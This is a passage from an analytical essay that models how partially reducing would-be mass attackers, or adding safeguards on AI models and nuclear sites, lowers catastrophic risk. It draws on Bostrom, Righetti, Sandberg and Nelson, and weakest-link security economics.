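The result also depends on where the logarithmic spread begins and ends. Bostrom's example begins at a million deaths per attacker, so the number of attackers needed never exceeds 1,200. If all 8,000 members of the residual attacked and succeeded, they would always be more than enough, and halving their number would not reduce the risk. With this range, halving the residual lowers the risk by 5 to 10 per cent only if between about 150 and 1,500 attackers would have succeeded before the halving, for example if one in ten of the 8,000 did.

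The historical record may be a reason to give less weight to the worst cases. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive and says nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who compared weapons using a lethality index. Nuclear weapons scored far higher than rifles in total but about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

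However, past weapons may be a poor guide to new ones. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking as an expert in explosives. Nielsen also notes that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, and a pathogen is less dangerous to people whose immune systems can fight it.

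Defences can change the number of attackers needed to cause a catastrophe. If a vaccine or a better building code doubles that number, the risk falls by exactly as much as if the number of remaining bad actors had halved, whichever scale is right.

### Willing people who fail

The reconstruction assumed that everyone in the residual attacks and succeeds. If some do not, the expected number of successes, λ, replaces N in the formula, as long as λ is large. For example, if each of 8,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance of success, λ is 80, and halving the residual cuts the risk by about 16 per cent.

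If each actor has only a 1 in 80,000 chance of success, λ is 0.1. Two successes are then so unlikely that nearly all of the risk comes from technologies for which one is enough. Halving the residual therefore cuts the risk by about half, a nearly proportional fall like the one in Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism.

Bostrom's figure is for Type-1 vulnerabilities, which he defines as involving technologies that are easy to use. It should not be applied to weapons so hard to build that nearly everyone who tries fails.

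### Harm short of devastation

Bostrom's measure counts only whether devastation occurs. Suppose a technology lets each user kill a million people and 400 people would use it. They would kill 400 million, a third of the number needed to count as devastation. Halving the number of users would save 200 million lives, but under this definition the risk of devastation would be zero before and after.

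Averaged over every kind of technology, partial reductions look only slightly better when measured by expected deaths than by the probability of devastation. Suppose 100 attackers succeed, and the deaths per attacker range from one million to all 8 billion people on a logarithmic scale, depending on the technology. Halving the number of attackers cuts the probability of devastation by 11 per cent, from 72 to 65 per cent, and expected deaths by 12 per cent, from 5.0 to 4.4 billion. The percentages are close because the worst technologies account for most of the expected deaths, and 50 attackers are more than enough to cause those deaths. But 12 per cent is still about 600 million lives, so a small percentage is no reason to dismiss a policy.

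Bostrom also limits his estimate to first-order effects, meaning the direct effect of having fewer willing people. He adds in a note that a general shift towards benevolence could help indirectly, by making society more cooperative and more willing to support stronger institutions. He also expects that once one person had destroyed a city with an easy weapon, the idea would occur to people everywhere. A smaller residual might therefore also help by delaying that first attack and the imitations it inspired.

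### When few people have the technology

Bostrom allows two exceptions, both involving small numbers. One is that a dangerous technology may at first require special equipment and training. If only 5,000 specialists can use it and one in a million of them is willing to, the chance that the group includes anyone dangerous is 0.5 per cent. Screening that catches half of such people lowers the chance to 0.25 per cent. The reduction is proportional because the expected number of dangerous people in the group is far below one, whereas the same rate across the world's population gives 8,000. Bostrom sees this as a reprieve of perhaps several years, during which governments could prepare other defences before the technology spreads.

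States are the other exception. Bostrom puts technologies that give powerful actors a strong incentive to cause destruction in a separate category, Type-2a. His example is a weapon that would let whichever nuclear power struck first escape retaliation. The danger might then depend on two superpowers or a handful of governments, and a change of attitude in one of them could matter a great deal. He notes that such a weapon would be much less alarming between countries with relations like those of Finland and Sweden. Changing a government's attitude is hard, but he considers it easier than changing the minds of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

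For Type-1 vulnerabilities, he concludes that states would need to be able to intercept almost anyone who begins to prepare an attack. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video for computers to analyse. He does not endorse the system overall and acknowledges that it could help a despotic regime stay in power.

### Can deradicalization shrink the residual?

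The astronomer Milan Ćirković focuses on the danger of despotism in his reply, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. Because its membership changes, he thinks it is more useful to ask what turns someone into a member. He argues that totalitarianism produces a significant share of the members, through both the cruelty of its regimes and the nihilism of its ideologies. The Ye Wenjie effect is named after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

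Suppose 400 people join the residual each year and stay for 20 years on average, which keeps its size at 8,000. If police arrest half the members once, new people keep joining, and the residual is back to 6,000 after about 14 years. If a government instead halves the number who join each year, the residual shrinks more slowly, but it settles at 4,000 and stays there as long as the policy lasts.

Ćirković proposes limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people who have already turned against humanity. Those who came to their views by opposing a totalitarian regime may be easier to reach, since their opposition suggests some moral sense. Ćirković accepts that this would not reduce the residual to zero, but thinks it would gain time. He also suspects that even a Type-1 attack would require a minimum number of people working together. If so, partial reductions would be more useful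 than Bostrom allows. For example, if an attack takes five people and teams form by chance, halving the residual leaves about 1 in 32 of the possible teams.

The reply also warns that if governments watch everyone to catch the residual, they may create the conditions that radicalize more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance. Under the reconstructed formula, this feedback would make surveillance less effective but not useless. Surveillance that stopped nine in ten of 8,000 people would cut the risk by 26 per cent, or by 18 per cent if it also doubled the residual.

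Ćirković's evidence is thin. The paper cites scholarship on totalitarianism, but its main case study is a novel, and it does not estimate how many would-be mass killers totalitarianism has produced. Aum Shinrikyo, one of the two groups that Bostrom names as likely users of such weapons, arose in democratic Japan. The cult's ideology might count as totalitarian under Ćirković's broad definition, but that breadth makes the claim hard to test.

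### The dispute over moral enhancement

A decade before Bostrom's paper, philosophers had a similar debate about using drugs or genetic changes to make people more moral. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that science was making it possible for very small groups to kill millions, and that in a population of billions some people would want to. They concluded that moral enhancement, if it ever became safe and effective, should be compulsory, because the people who most needed it would be the least inclined to take it.

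Suppose that half of the world volunteers for enhancement, but only one in ten of the 8,000 people in the residual does. Then 7,200 remain, and under the reconstructed formula the risk falls by about 1 per cent.

According to the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Vojin Rakić argues that compulsory moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to choose to act morally, which he considers essential to being human. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, uses Persson and Savulescu's own reasoning against them. They write that "it is enough if very few of us are malevolent", yet they expect enhancement only to reduce malevolence, not eliminate it. Even if everyone took it, a few dangerous people could remain. It would also do nothing about people who cause disasters through incompetence. Harris would rather speed up science, partly because it could produce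 a vaccine against an engineered disease in time. In the terms used above, that would raise the number of attackers needed instead of reducing the number willing.

A measure that blocked harmful acts directly would not depend on how many people remained malevolent. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends a hypothetical "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents only the morally atrocious ones. They argue that it would leave people extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the freedom lost. Like Bostrom's surveillance system, it would have to work almost perfectly.

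Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, makes the most developed case for partial, voluntary uptake. Vaccination protects unvaccinated people because a disease dies out when too few people can catch it. Gibson suggests that bad behaviour spreads similarly, citing research in which rudeness passed from person to person within organizations. If enough people took moral enhancement, fewer of the rest would pick up destructive ideas. Gibson admits that this would not directly stop determined individuals, and leaves them to the police and counterterrorism agencies.

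Contagion could make a partial reduction in bad actors lower the risk by much more. Suppose that 800 people become dangerous on their own and that each dangerous person radicalizes 0.9 others on average, leaving a residual of 8,000. If a random half of the population takes an enhancement that fully protects them, only 400 people become dangerous on their own, and each dangerous person radicalizes 0.45 others on average. The residual falls to about 730 instead of 4,000, and the risk falls by 27 per cent instead of 7.7 per cent.

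These figures assume very strong contagion, and rudeness in an office is weak evidence that the wish to kill millions spreads in the same way. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that enhancement could increase the threat from certain kinds of malicious people while reducing it from others. The calculation also assumes that people at risk of becoming dangerous are as likely to volunteer as anyone else. If only one in ten of them volunteered, the residual would be about 3,800, and the risk would fall by only 8 per cent.

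## Removing the least dangerous actors first

Like voluntary moral enhancement, many safeguards mostly affect less dangerous people, because the actors who are easiest to stop are often the least likely to succeed. Someone who gives up when an AI model refuses a request would probably also have given up during months of failed laboratory work. A safeguard can therefore stop most of the people who want to cause a catastrophe and still leave most of the risk.

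### Counting actors or counting successes

Imagine that 1,000 people want to start a pandemic. Of these, 990 are novices, who each have a 1 in a million chance of succeeding in a given year, and ten are experts, who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. These figures are invented. The expected number of successes per year is:

λ = 990 × 0.000001 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.00099 + 0.01 = 0.01099

The experts make up 1 per cent of the actors but 91 per cent of the expected successes. A safeguard that stops 90 per cent of the novices and none of the experts removes 891 people, or 89 per cent of the actors, but cuts λ by only 8 per cent. Arresting one expert would cut λ by 9 per cent.

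The proportional fall in λ is the sum, across groups, of each group's share of λ multiplied by the fraction of that group the safeguard stops. The elasticity of λ with respect to the number of novices is therefore the novices' share of λ, which is 0.09 in this example. Because λ is small, the probability of at least one success falls by almost the same percentage as λ.

The same safeguard could become much more valuable if an AI model helps novices but not experts, who already have the information it provides. If the model raises each novice's chance to 1 in 10,000, the novices add 0.099 to λ instead of 0.00099, and stopping 90 per cent of them cuts λ by 82 per cent.

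AI may also help experts. In discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants stressed that language models make biological knowledge available to more people. Others were more concerned about specialized design tools, which may make sophisticated actors more capable. The last row of the table assumes that AI also makes each expert ten times as likely to succeed.

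| Case | λ without the safeguard | λ with the safeguard | Fall in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.011 | 0.010 | 8% |
| AI helps novices only | 0.109 | 0.020 | 82% |
| AI helps novices and experts | 0.199 | 0.110 | 45% |

In the second row, the safeguard cuts λ by 82 per cent, but λ is still 81 per cent higher than it was before the AI model existed, because 99 novices continue to benefit from the model.

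The calculation also assumes that the novices who get past the safeguard are no more capable than those it stops, but they are likely to be more skilled and patient. If each of the 99 who get past were three times as likely to succeed as the average novice, the safeguard would cut λ by 64 per cent instead of 82.

### Who could attack, and who would try

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how much different groups of people contribute to the risk of a "lone wolf" attack causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. "Lone wolves" here means up to five people who are not acting for a state or terrorist organization. Righetti sorts potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others.

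Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an attack at 0.35 per cent from the biologists as a group, 0.1 per cent from the graduates and 0.05 per cent from everyone else. The 150,000 biologists therefore pose more risk than the other 220 million people combined.

Besides a difference in skill, Righetti assumes that capable biologists are ten times as likely to try as capable graduates, at 0.3 per million per year compared with 0.03. Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and people with a good chance of success have more reason to try. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of mailing anthrax in the US in 2001, was an anthrax researcher. These rates are largely guesswork, based partly on comparisons with other rare crimes such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, and the plausible range for biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 per million per year.

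Righetti then considers a future AI system that raises the share of graduates who could make an influenza virus from 1 to 11 per cent and helps attackers plan. In this scenario the share of biologists who could make a virus doubles, and the share of other people rises tenfold. Righetti also doubles the rate at which people outside the biologist group try, since better odds would tempt more of them. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates for each group gives these shares of the expected attacks:

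| Group | Number of people | Share of attacks without the AI system | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 74% | 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 19% | 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 6% | 18% |

A safeguard that stopped 90 per cent of the people outside the biologist group would cut expected attacks by 23 per cent without the AI system and by 71 per cent with it. This difference is smaller than in the invented example but in the same direction.

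Counting the people able to carry out an attack can overstate the danger, just as it can overstate the benefit of a safeguard. In Righetti's scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, because most of the newly capable people are less inclined to try than the biologists who were already capable.

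### The risk chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a general model in *Who Should We Fear More* to find out whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological threat. Actors' power in the model follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and every tenfold increase in power makes actors rarer by the same factor.

In the model, an attack is a chain of steps from the first intention to the release of a pathogen, and an actor has to pass all of them. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest actors to nearly 100 per cent for the strongest. The steps are independent, so if they are equally hard, an actor with chance p of passing one step has chance pⁿ of passing all n.

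A small example with invented numbers has the same features. There are 10,000 weak actors, 100 middling actors with ten times as much power, and one powerful actor with a hundred times as much. All of them try, and their chances of passing each step are 10, 50 and 90 per cent respectively.

| Steps in the chain | Weak actors' share of expected successes | Middling actors' share | Powerful actor's share | Fall in λ from stopping 90% of weak actors |
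|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 86% |
| 2 | 79% | 20% | 0.6% | 72% |
| 4 | 13% | 79% | 8% | 11% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 22% | 78% | under 0.001% |

Each extra step multiplies the ratio of the powerful actor's chance of success to a weak actor's by nine. The 10,000 weak actors together outweigh the powerful one only if the chain has four steps or fewer.

Sandberg and Nelson found that if a biological attack occurred, the perpetrator would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But if an attack requires fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does the most to limit who can succeed.

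Later work sometimes reports this result backwards. Montague's *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* begins by attributing to Sandberg and Nelson the view that weak actors as a class "represent the bulk of the danger". In their model, that is true only when the chain is short.

An AI model that reliably completes a step for its users in effect shortens the chain. In the example, going from four steps to two raises the weak actors' share of expected successes from 13 to 79 per cent, and total expected successes rise sixteenfold. Stopping weak actors becomes much more worthwhile, but preserving a step may be better. With two steps left, stopping 90 per cent of the weak actors cuts expected successes by 72 per cent, whereas restoring a third step cuts them by 82 per cent. Restoring a step also makes success harder for the middling actors, which stopping weak actors does not.

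The kind of actor also determines which information is worth withholding. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that sharing easily discovered facts does little harm if the threat comes from a few sophisticated actors, because those actors probably know them already. If the threat comes from many unsophisticated actors, having to find even an easily discovered fact can be an obstacle that a lot of them would never overcome alone. By this reasoning, an AI model that refuses to explain textbook material might stop some novices but would hardly slow a state weapons programme.

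### One step much harder than the rest

Montague argues that novices were never a serious threat to cause a global catastrophe with an engineered organism, because the testing required is far beyond them. Such an organism would have to spread widely and be unfamiliar to the people defending against it. Nobody can predict from an organism's design whether it will spread in the real world, so its makers would have to test this again each time they changed the design.

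Montague estimates that this testing is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the steps before it. Only a deliberate programme with large resources could do it. He thinks advances in AI would make little difference, because the obstacle is a lack of data about the environment, not of computing power.

If Montague is right, controls on access to biotechnology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, add little security, because they stop people who could not have caused a global catastrophe anyway, and an organization that could afford the testing could also afford to evade them. The controls also slow the legitimate researchers who develop countermeasures. He would prefer intelligence agencies to look for the large programmes that such testing requires.

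This strengthens Sandberg and Nelson's result, although he presents it as a challenge to them. Suppose the two-step chain in the example gains a third step, which a weak actor has a 1 in a million chance of passing, a middling actor 1 in 10,000, and the powerful actor 1 in 10. The powerful actor's share of expected successes rises from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent. Even if AI made the two easier steps certain for everyone, the share would be 83 per cent, and stopping 90 per cent of the weak actors would cut λ by less than 8 per cent.

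Montague estimates the difficulty of this step from general principles, without measurements, and his estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand. His argument also covers only novel organisms. He accepts that known organisms can be dangerous, but thinks defenders would cope better with them because they would know what they were facing.

Righetti's estimates are for known viruses and assume a 20 per cent chance that a release would cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Montague and Righetti could therefore both be right. Novices with AI might account for much of the risk of an epidemic that kills thousands or even millions, but for little of the risk to civilization.

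### Lone novices, terrorist groups and states

AI companies focus on novices when they test for biological risks. Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Researchers have since run trials to measure that help.

Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that this focus is too narrow. They say companies treat a "lone wolf virus terrorist" as the most serious threat and give far less attention to states and terrorist groups. Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson coauthored the risk chain model.

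Hersman and Nelson also argue that testing AI for pandemic virus risks reveals little about the risks from chemical weapons or explosives, which require different technical steps. Someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today might be rehearsing for a biological one. Companies lack the classified intelligence to judge which groups are dangerous, and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users, so Hersman and Nelson want the two to work together.

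A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, defends focusing on people with few resources. Its author thinks that most of the risk of a biological catastrophe comes from non-state actors, because many people and groups would be motivated to cause one if the technology were widely available. The author also thinks that bioterrorism has been rare and ineffective so far mostly because it is technically difficult, and that AI could change that.

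States seem less likely to attack on purpose, since a contagious weapon could spread to their own populations. The author attributes over 80 per cent of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorized releases, and therefore recommends safeguards on AI models, screening of DNA orders and more intelligence work. The author admits that the estimates rest largely on intuition.

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a reply to Hersman and Nelson, Mauroni thinks an untrained loner would struggle to obtain the right pathogen strain and spread it effectively, even with an AI model that had no safeguards, and would be more likely to buy a rifle. He sees no reason for states to want AI-designed weapons when older ones would serve them well enough, and he challenges others to name a terrorist group with such plans. He considers it easier to find and act against dangerous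 people than to regulate AI.

These positions imply very different benefits from stopping novices. If the forum post is right, a safeguard that stopped most people with few resources would remove much of the total risk. On Montague's view, it would remove almost none of the risk of a global catastrophe. On Mauroni's, novices pose so little danger that stopping even most of them would save few lives.

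Hersman and Nelson do not say how much of the risk each kind of actor poses, but their concern about groups and states suggests that estimates for lone actors overstate how much the safeguard reduces total risk. Suppose groups and states pose as much risk as the lone actors in Righetti's AI scenario. The safeguard that cut attacks by lone actors by 71 per cent would then cut total risk by only 35 per cent.

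However, a state laboratory with its own specialists may gain little from a chatbot, so an AI developer may achieve little by refusing its requests. Righetti chose to study lone actors partly because they are among the least capable today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. One can therefore believe that a state or large organization is the most likely perpetrator and still think AI developers should concentrate on novices.

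This defence is weaker for groups in the middle, such as Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had money and more than five members working on weapons, so it falls outside Righetti's definition of a lone wolf. Montague considers such groups the most relevant threat because they may be large enough to pay for the hardest step but small enough to escape notice. In the four-step chain, middling actors account for 79 per cent of expected successes, and stopping weak actors prevents none of these.

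A team of trained people with a budget might gain a lot from an AI model, unlike a state with its own experts, and could put more effort into defeating the safeguards than a lone novice could. According to *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a safeguard that works in one case will probably not work against every actor. A developer that tested its safeguards only on novices would learn little about how well they work against such a team.

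## Attackers who choose the least protected route

A capable team that finds one AI model well protected can try another. Switching to a less protected route is called substitution, and the calculations so far omit it. In them, an actor who meets a safeguard either gives up or carries on with a lower chance of success. If the actor can move to another model, supplier or building, the safeguard's effect depends on how well other people have protected those alternatives.

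### Minimum, sum and maximum

Economists first studied this problem as a question about public goods, which are benefits, like flood defence, that people share whether or not they helped to pay. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways in which individual efforts can combine into a shared level of protection, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems. If n defenders make efforts x₁ to xₙ, the level of protection F is:

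total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Varian uses a walled city as an illustration. If the strength of a single wall comes from the combined work of all its builders, protection depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb it at the lowest point, protection depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, protection depends on the best shot.

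Suppose three defenders make efforts of 2, 5 and 8 units, and one of them then doubles their effort.

| Who doubles their effort | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| The first defender | 17 | 4 | 8 |
| The second defender | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| The third defender | 23 | 2 | 16 |

When efforts add up, every defender's work helps, but in the weakest-link column only the first defender can improve the outcome, and only up to 5 units. At that point the second defender becomes the weak point.

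Varian also calculates how much effort each defender makes when each acts in its own interest. Suppose the chance of the system holding is 1 − e^(−F), each unit of effort costs 1, and a working system is worth 10 to company A and 4 to company B. Acting alone, each company adds effort until one more unit would cost more than it is worth. A stops when the system has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and B stops at 75 per cent.

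Under total effort, A provides all the protection and B free-rides, because A already provides more than B would alone. Varian reaches the same result for best shot. Under weakest link nobody can free-ride, since a company that does nothing leaves everyone with no protection. But A gains nothing by doing more than B, so the chance of holding is at most 75 per cent. It could be lower, because each company will do little if it expects the other to do little. The best level, given the benefits and costs to both companies, would be about 86 per cent.

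Varian finds that when defenders' costs vary, adding defenders makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest link. In the weakest-link case, a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive. The at-least-one formula shows how this risk grows with the number of defenders. If each AI developer has a 10 per cent chance of offering a badly protected model, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three developers and 88 per cent with twenty.

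The right legal remedy also differs. When security depends on total effort, Varian recommends fining the defender who can prevent failure at the lowest cost. When it depends on the weakest link, making defenders pay for every failure does not always produce enough effort, so a court should set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. In the example, a standard at the 86 per cent level would give B a reason to do more and A a reason to match it.

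### The weakest target

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, add a game they call the weakest target. Each participant's expected loss from an attack is:

expected loss = p × L × (1 − s) × (1 − H)

Here p is the chance of an attack and L is the loss if it succeeds. H is the level of protection and s is the level of self-insurance, such as keeping backups, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In Hirshleifer's three cases, H is the same for everyone. In the weakest-target game, the attacker compromises only the participants with the least protection.

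Suppose three uninsured companies have protection levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, an attack is certain, and each company could lose 100. If the lowest level of protection applies to everyone, each company loses 80 on average. If the attacker hits only the weakest target, the third company loses 80 on average and the others lose nothing. In the second case, even a poorly protected company can avoid a loss if its protection is slightly better than another company's.

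AI developers can be in a weakest-target game while the public is in a weakest-link game. The developer whose model an attacker used faces the lawsuits and loss of reputation, and its competitors may escape both. The victims of a pandemic suffer equally whichever model the attacker used. A developer may therefore stop improving its safeguards once they are better than a competitor's, even though the risk to the public has not changed.

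Self-insurance, by contrast, reduces a participant's loss however badly others protect themselves. A vaccine stockpile does the same for a country, and an attacker cannot avoid it by choosing another AI model.

### Fixing the weakest nuclear sites

Partial measures can also be unusually effective if they target the weakest points. Bunn argues that the sites with the worst security account for most of the risk of nuclear theft, because thieves are more likely to choose them and more likely to succeed there. When he wrote, some research reactors using highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, had no more security than a night watchman and a chain-link fence.

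Some earlier models gave every site a fixed chance of theft, so risk rose in proportion to the number of sites. Others made risk proportional to the amount of nuclear material. Bunn assumes instead that a few groups make a few theft attempts. Under that assumption, a new site adds to the risk mainly if it gives those groups an easier target, and a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten.

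In an invented example with 100 sites, thieves have a 50 per cent chance of success at five sites and a 2 per cent chance at the other 95. Security upgrades then reduce the chance at the five weak sites to 2 per cent.

| Upgrades | Chance of theft if the thieves pick a site at random | Chance if they find the weakest site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 50% |
| Four of the five weak sites | 2.5% | 50% |
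| All five weak sites | 2% | 2% |

Upgrading 5 per cent of the sites cuts the risk by 55 per cent if thieves choose at random and by 96 per cent if they find the weakest site. Both reductions are far more than proportional to the number of sites upgraded. But if thieves find the weakest site, the entire reduction comes with the fifth upgrade, so a government that stopped after four would have spent most of the money without reducing the risk.

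Countries set their own rules for nuclear security, so Bunn expects the weak sites to cluster in a few of them. Upgrading or emptying those sites could reduce the risk dramatically for a modest sum. He cautions that terrorists can operate more freely in some countries than in others, so a site in Pakistan needs stronger security than a similar one in Canada. He also warns that terrorists may respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons. If that raised their chance of success from 2 to 10 per cent at every site in the example, upgraded or not, the upgrades would still have cut the risk by 80 per cent.

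### Why most weak passwords go unpunished

Most internet users would be in serious trouble if attackers always found the weakest point. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most users are not. About a fifth of users chose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the share whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5 per cent.

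Their explanation is that a criminal who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. Suppose trying the name of someone's dog as their password costs $1 in research, opens one bank account in 1,000, and brings in $200 from each account it opens. The criminal earns 20 cents for every dollar spent. A million of a billion users would be worth attacking, but the criminal can't tell who they are without paying for the research. If one user in 100 chose such a password, the same attack would earn $2 per dollar, and all the users who did so would be at risk. Each careful user therefore lowers the attack's average return, which helps protect careless users too.

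Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that the average gain from such an attack, counting failures as well as successes, must exceed its cost. Finding good targets is a large part of that cost. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the criminal must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones.

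Herley also says that this reasoning fails if the attacker's gain is unlimited or the attack costs nothing, because the defender then cannot neglect any weakness. No criminal's gain is unlimited, but someone who wants to destroy civilization does not need to make a profit and may need to succeed only once. Such a person can also find a weak target more easily, because there are far fewer capable AI models than bank customers and anyone can test how a model responds by asking it questions. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers with non-financial motives, so their analysis is a poor reason to expect that would-be mass killers will overlook a badly protected model. It may still apply to criminals who use AI for fraud.

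Jaap-Henk Hoepman's *The Weakest Link Fallacy* raises a different objection, that good designers build security in layers rather than as a chain, much as aeroplanes are built to land after one engine fails. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock in a house still has to get past the alarm.

Layers and alternative routes can be combined in one formula. If an attack has several steps, and the attacker can choose the easiest route at each, then:

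chance of success = (best chance at step 1) × (best chance at step 2) × …

Suppose a burglar has a 10 per cent chance of getting through the front door, a 50 per cent chance of getting through the back door, and a 20 per cent chance of avoiding an alarm that covers the whole house. The burglar uses the back door and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A better front lock does not reduce this risk. Halving the chance of avoiding the alarm reduces it proportionally, to 5 per cent. But if the alarm covers only the front door, the burglar can use the back door and succeed 50 per cent of the time.

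Hoepman is right about layers that every attacker must pass, and he accepts that the weakest lock still matters within a layer. A developer that trains its model to refuse, filters its answers and monitors its users has built three layers on one route, but an attacker who uses another company's model avoids all three.

The weakest-link claim holds when attackers can compare routes, switch between them easily and get equal value from each. Nuclear theft may not meet the first condition. Security at some nuclear sites was poor, yet there is no confirmed case of terrorists attacking one from outside with the clear aim of stealing a weapon or its ingredients, which Bunn calls "something of a puzzle". He suggests that terrorists may not know which sites hold suitable material, or may fear the response to an open assault.

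### Three AI services

Suppose three AI services are equally useful to an attacker, but misusing the first would take 200 hours, the second 40 hours and the third 5 hours. An attacker who can compare them uses the third.

| Change | First service | Second service | Third service | Hours the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Double the first | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Raise the third to 100 | 200 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
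| Raise the second and third to 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the protection of the first service raises the industry average from 82 to 148 hours but does not slow the attacker. Adding 95 hours of protection to the third service delays the attacker by only 35 hours, because the attacker then moves to the second.

The time needed to switch services weakens this result. Suppose it takes 50 hours to find an unfamiliar service and learn to use it. An attacker who knows only the second service will stay, because 40 hours there is less than 55 elsewhere. One who knows only the first service will still move, because 55 hours is much less than 200. Switching time therefore protects services with moderately good safeguards but does little for a company that is far ahead of the others.

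How much a safeguard reduces the risk also depends on what the alternative offers. If a safeguard blocks a share b of the attackers, a share d of those blocked switch, and their chance of success after switching is r times what it was before, then:

fall in risk = b × (1 − d × r)

A safeguard that blocks 60 per cent of attackers cuts the risk by 60 per cent if none of them switch to another model. If five in six of those blocked switch to an equally good model, the risk falls by 10 per cent. If the same number switch but the other model makes them only half as likely to succeed, it falls by 35 per cent. These figures assume that expected successes are few, that all attackers were equally dangerous to begin with, and that blocked attackers who do not switch give up.

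A developer could easily mistake one of these cases for another, because misuse of the protected service falls by 60 per cent in all three. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that a developer sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring.

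### The time before open models catch up

The strongest models are usually proprietary, so their developers' safeguards have some value even when attackers can switch models. An attacker blocked by the safeguards on the best model must use a weaker one. The safeguards lose this value when a less protected model becomes equally capable.

Open-weight models are the obvious alternative, because nobody monitors how people use a private copy. They trail proprietary models by an estimated three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days they take to match proprietary models' scores. As of 3 December 2026, the most recent lags were 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

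Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open models lag proprietary ones by about four months on average. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks models can complete, is 4.4 months. The gap may be wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking skill, matched the scores of proprietary models from six to seven months earlier.

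None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, where the lag could be longer or shorter. They also compare averages over many tasks, and an attacker may need only some of those tasks. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an earlier Moonshot model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. The model was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting new flaws.

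What a lag is worth depends on how quickly the danger grows. Suppose the expected number of successes due to AI doubles every D months as models improve, and that perfect safeguards on proprietary models force every attacker to use models from L months earlier. At any moment the safeguards reduce that part of the risk by:

fall in risk = 1 − 2^(−L/D)

If the doubling time is a year, a lag of 93 days gives a fall of 16 per cent and a lag of seven months gives a fall of 33 per cent. If the doubling time is six months, the falls are 30 and 55 per cent. These are upper limits, since no safeguard is perfect.

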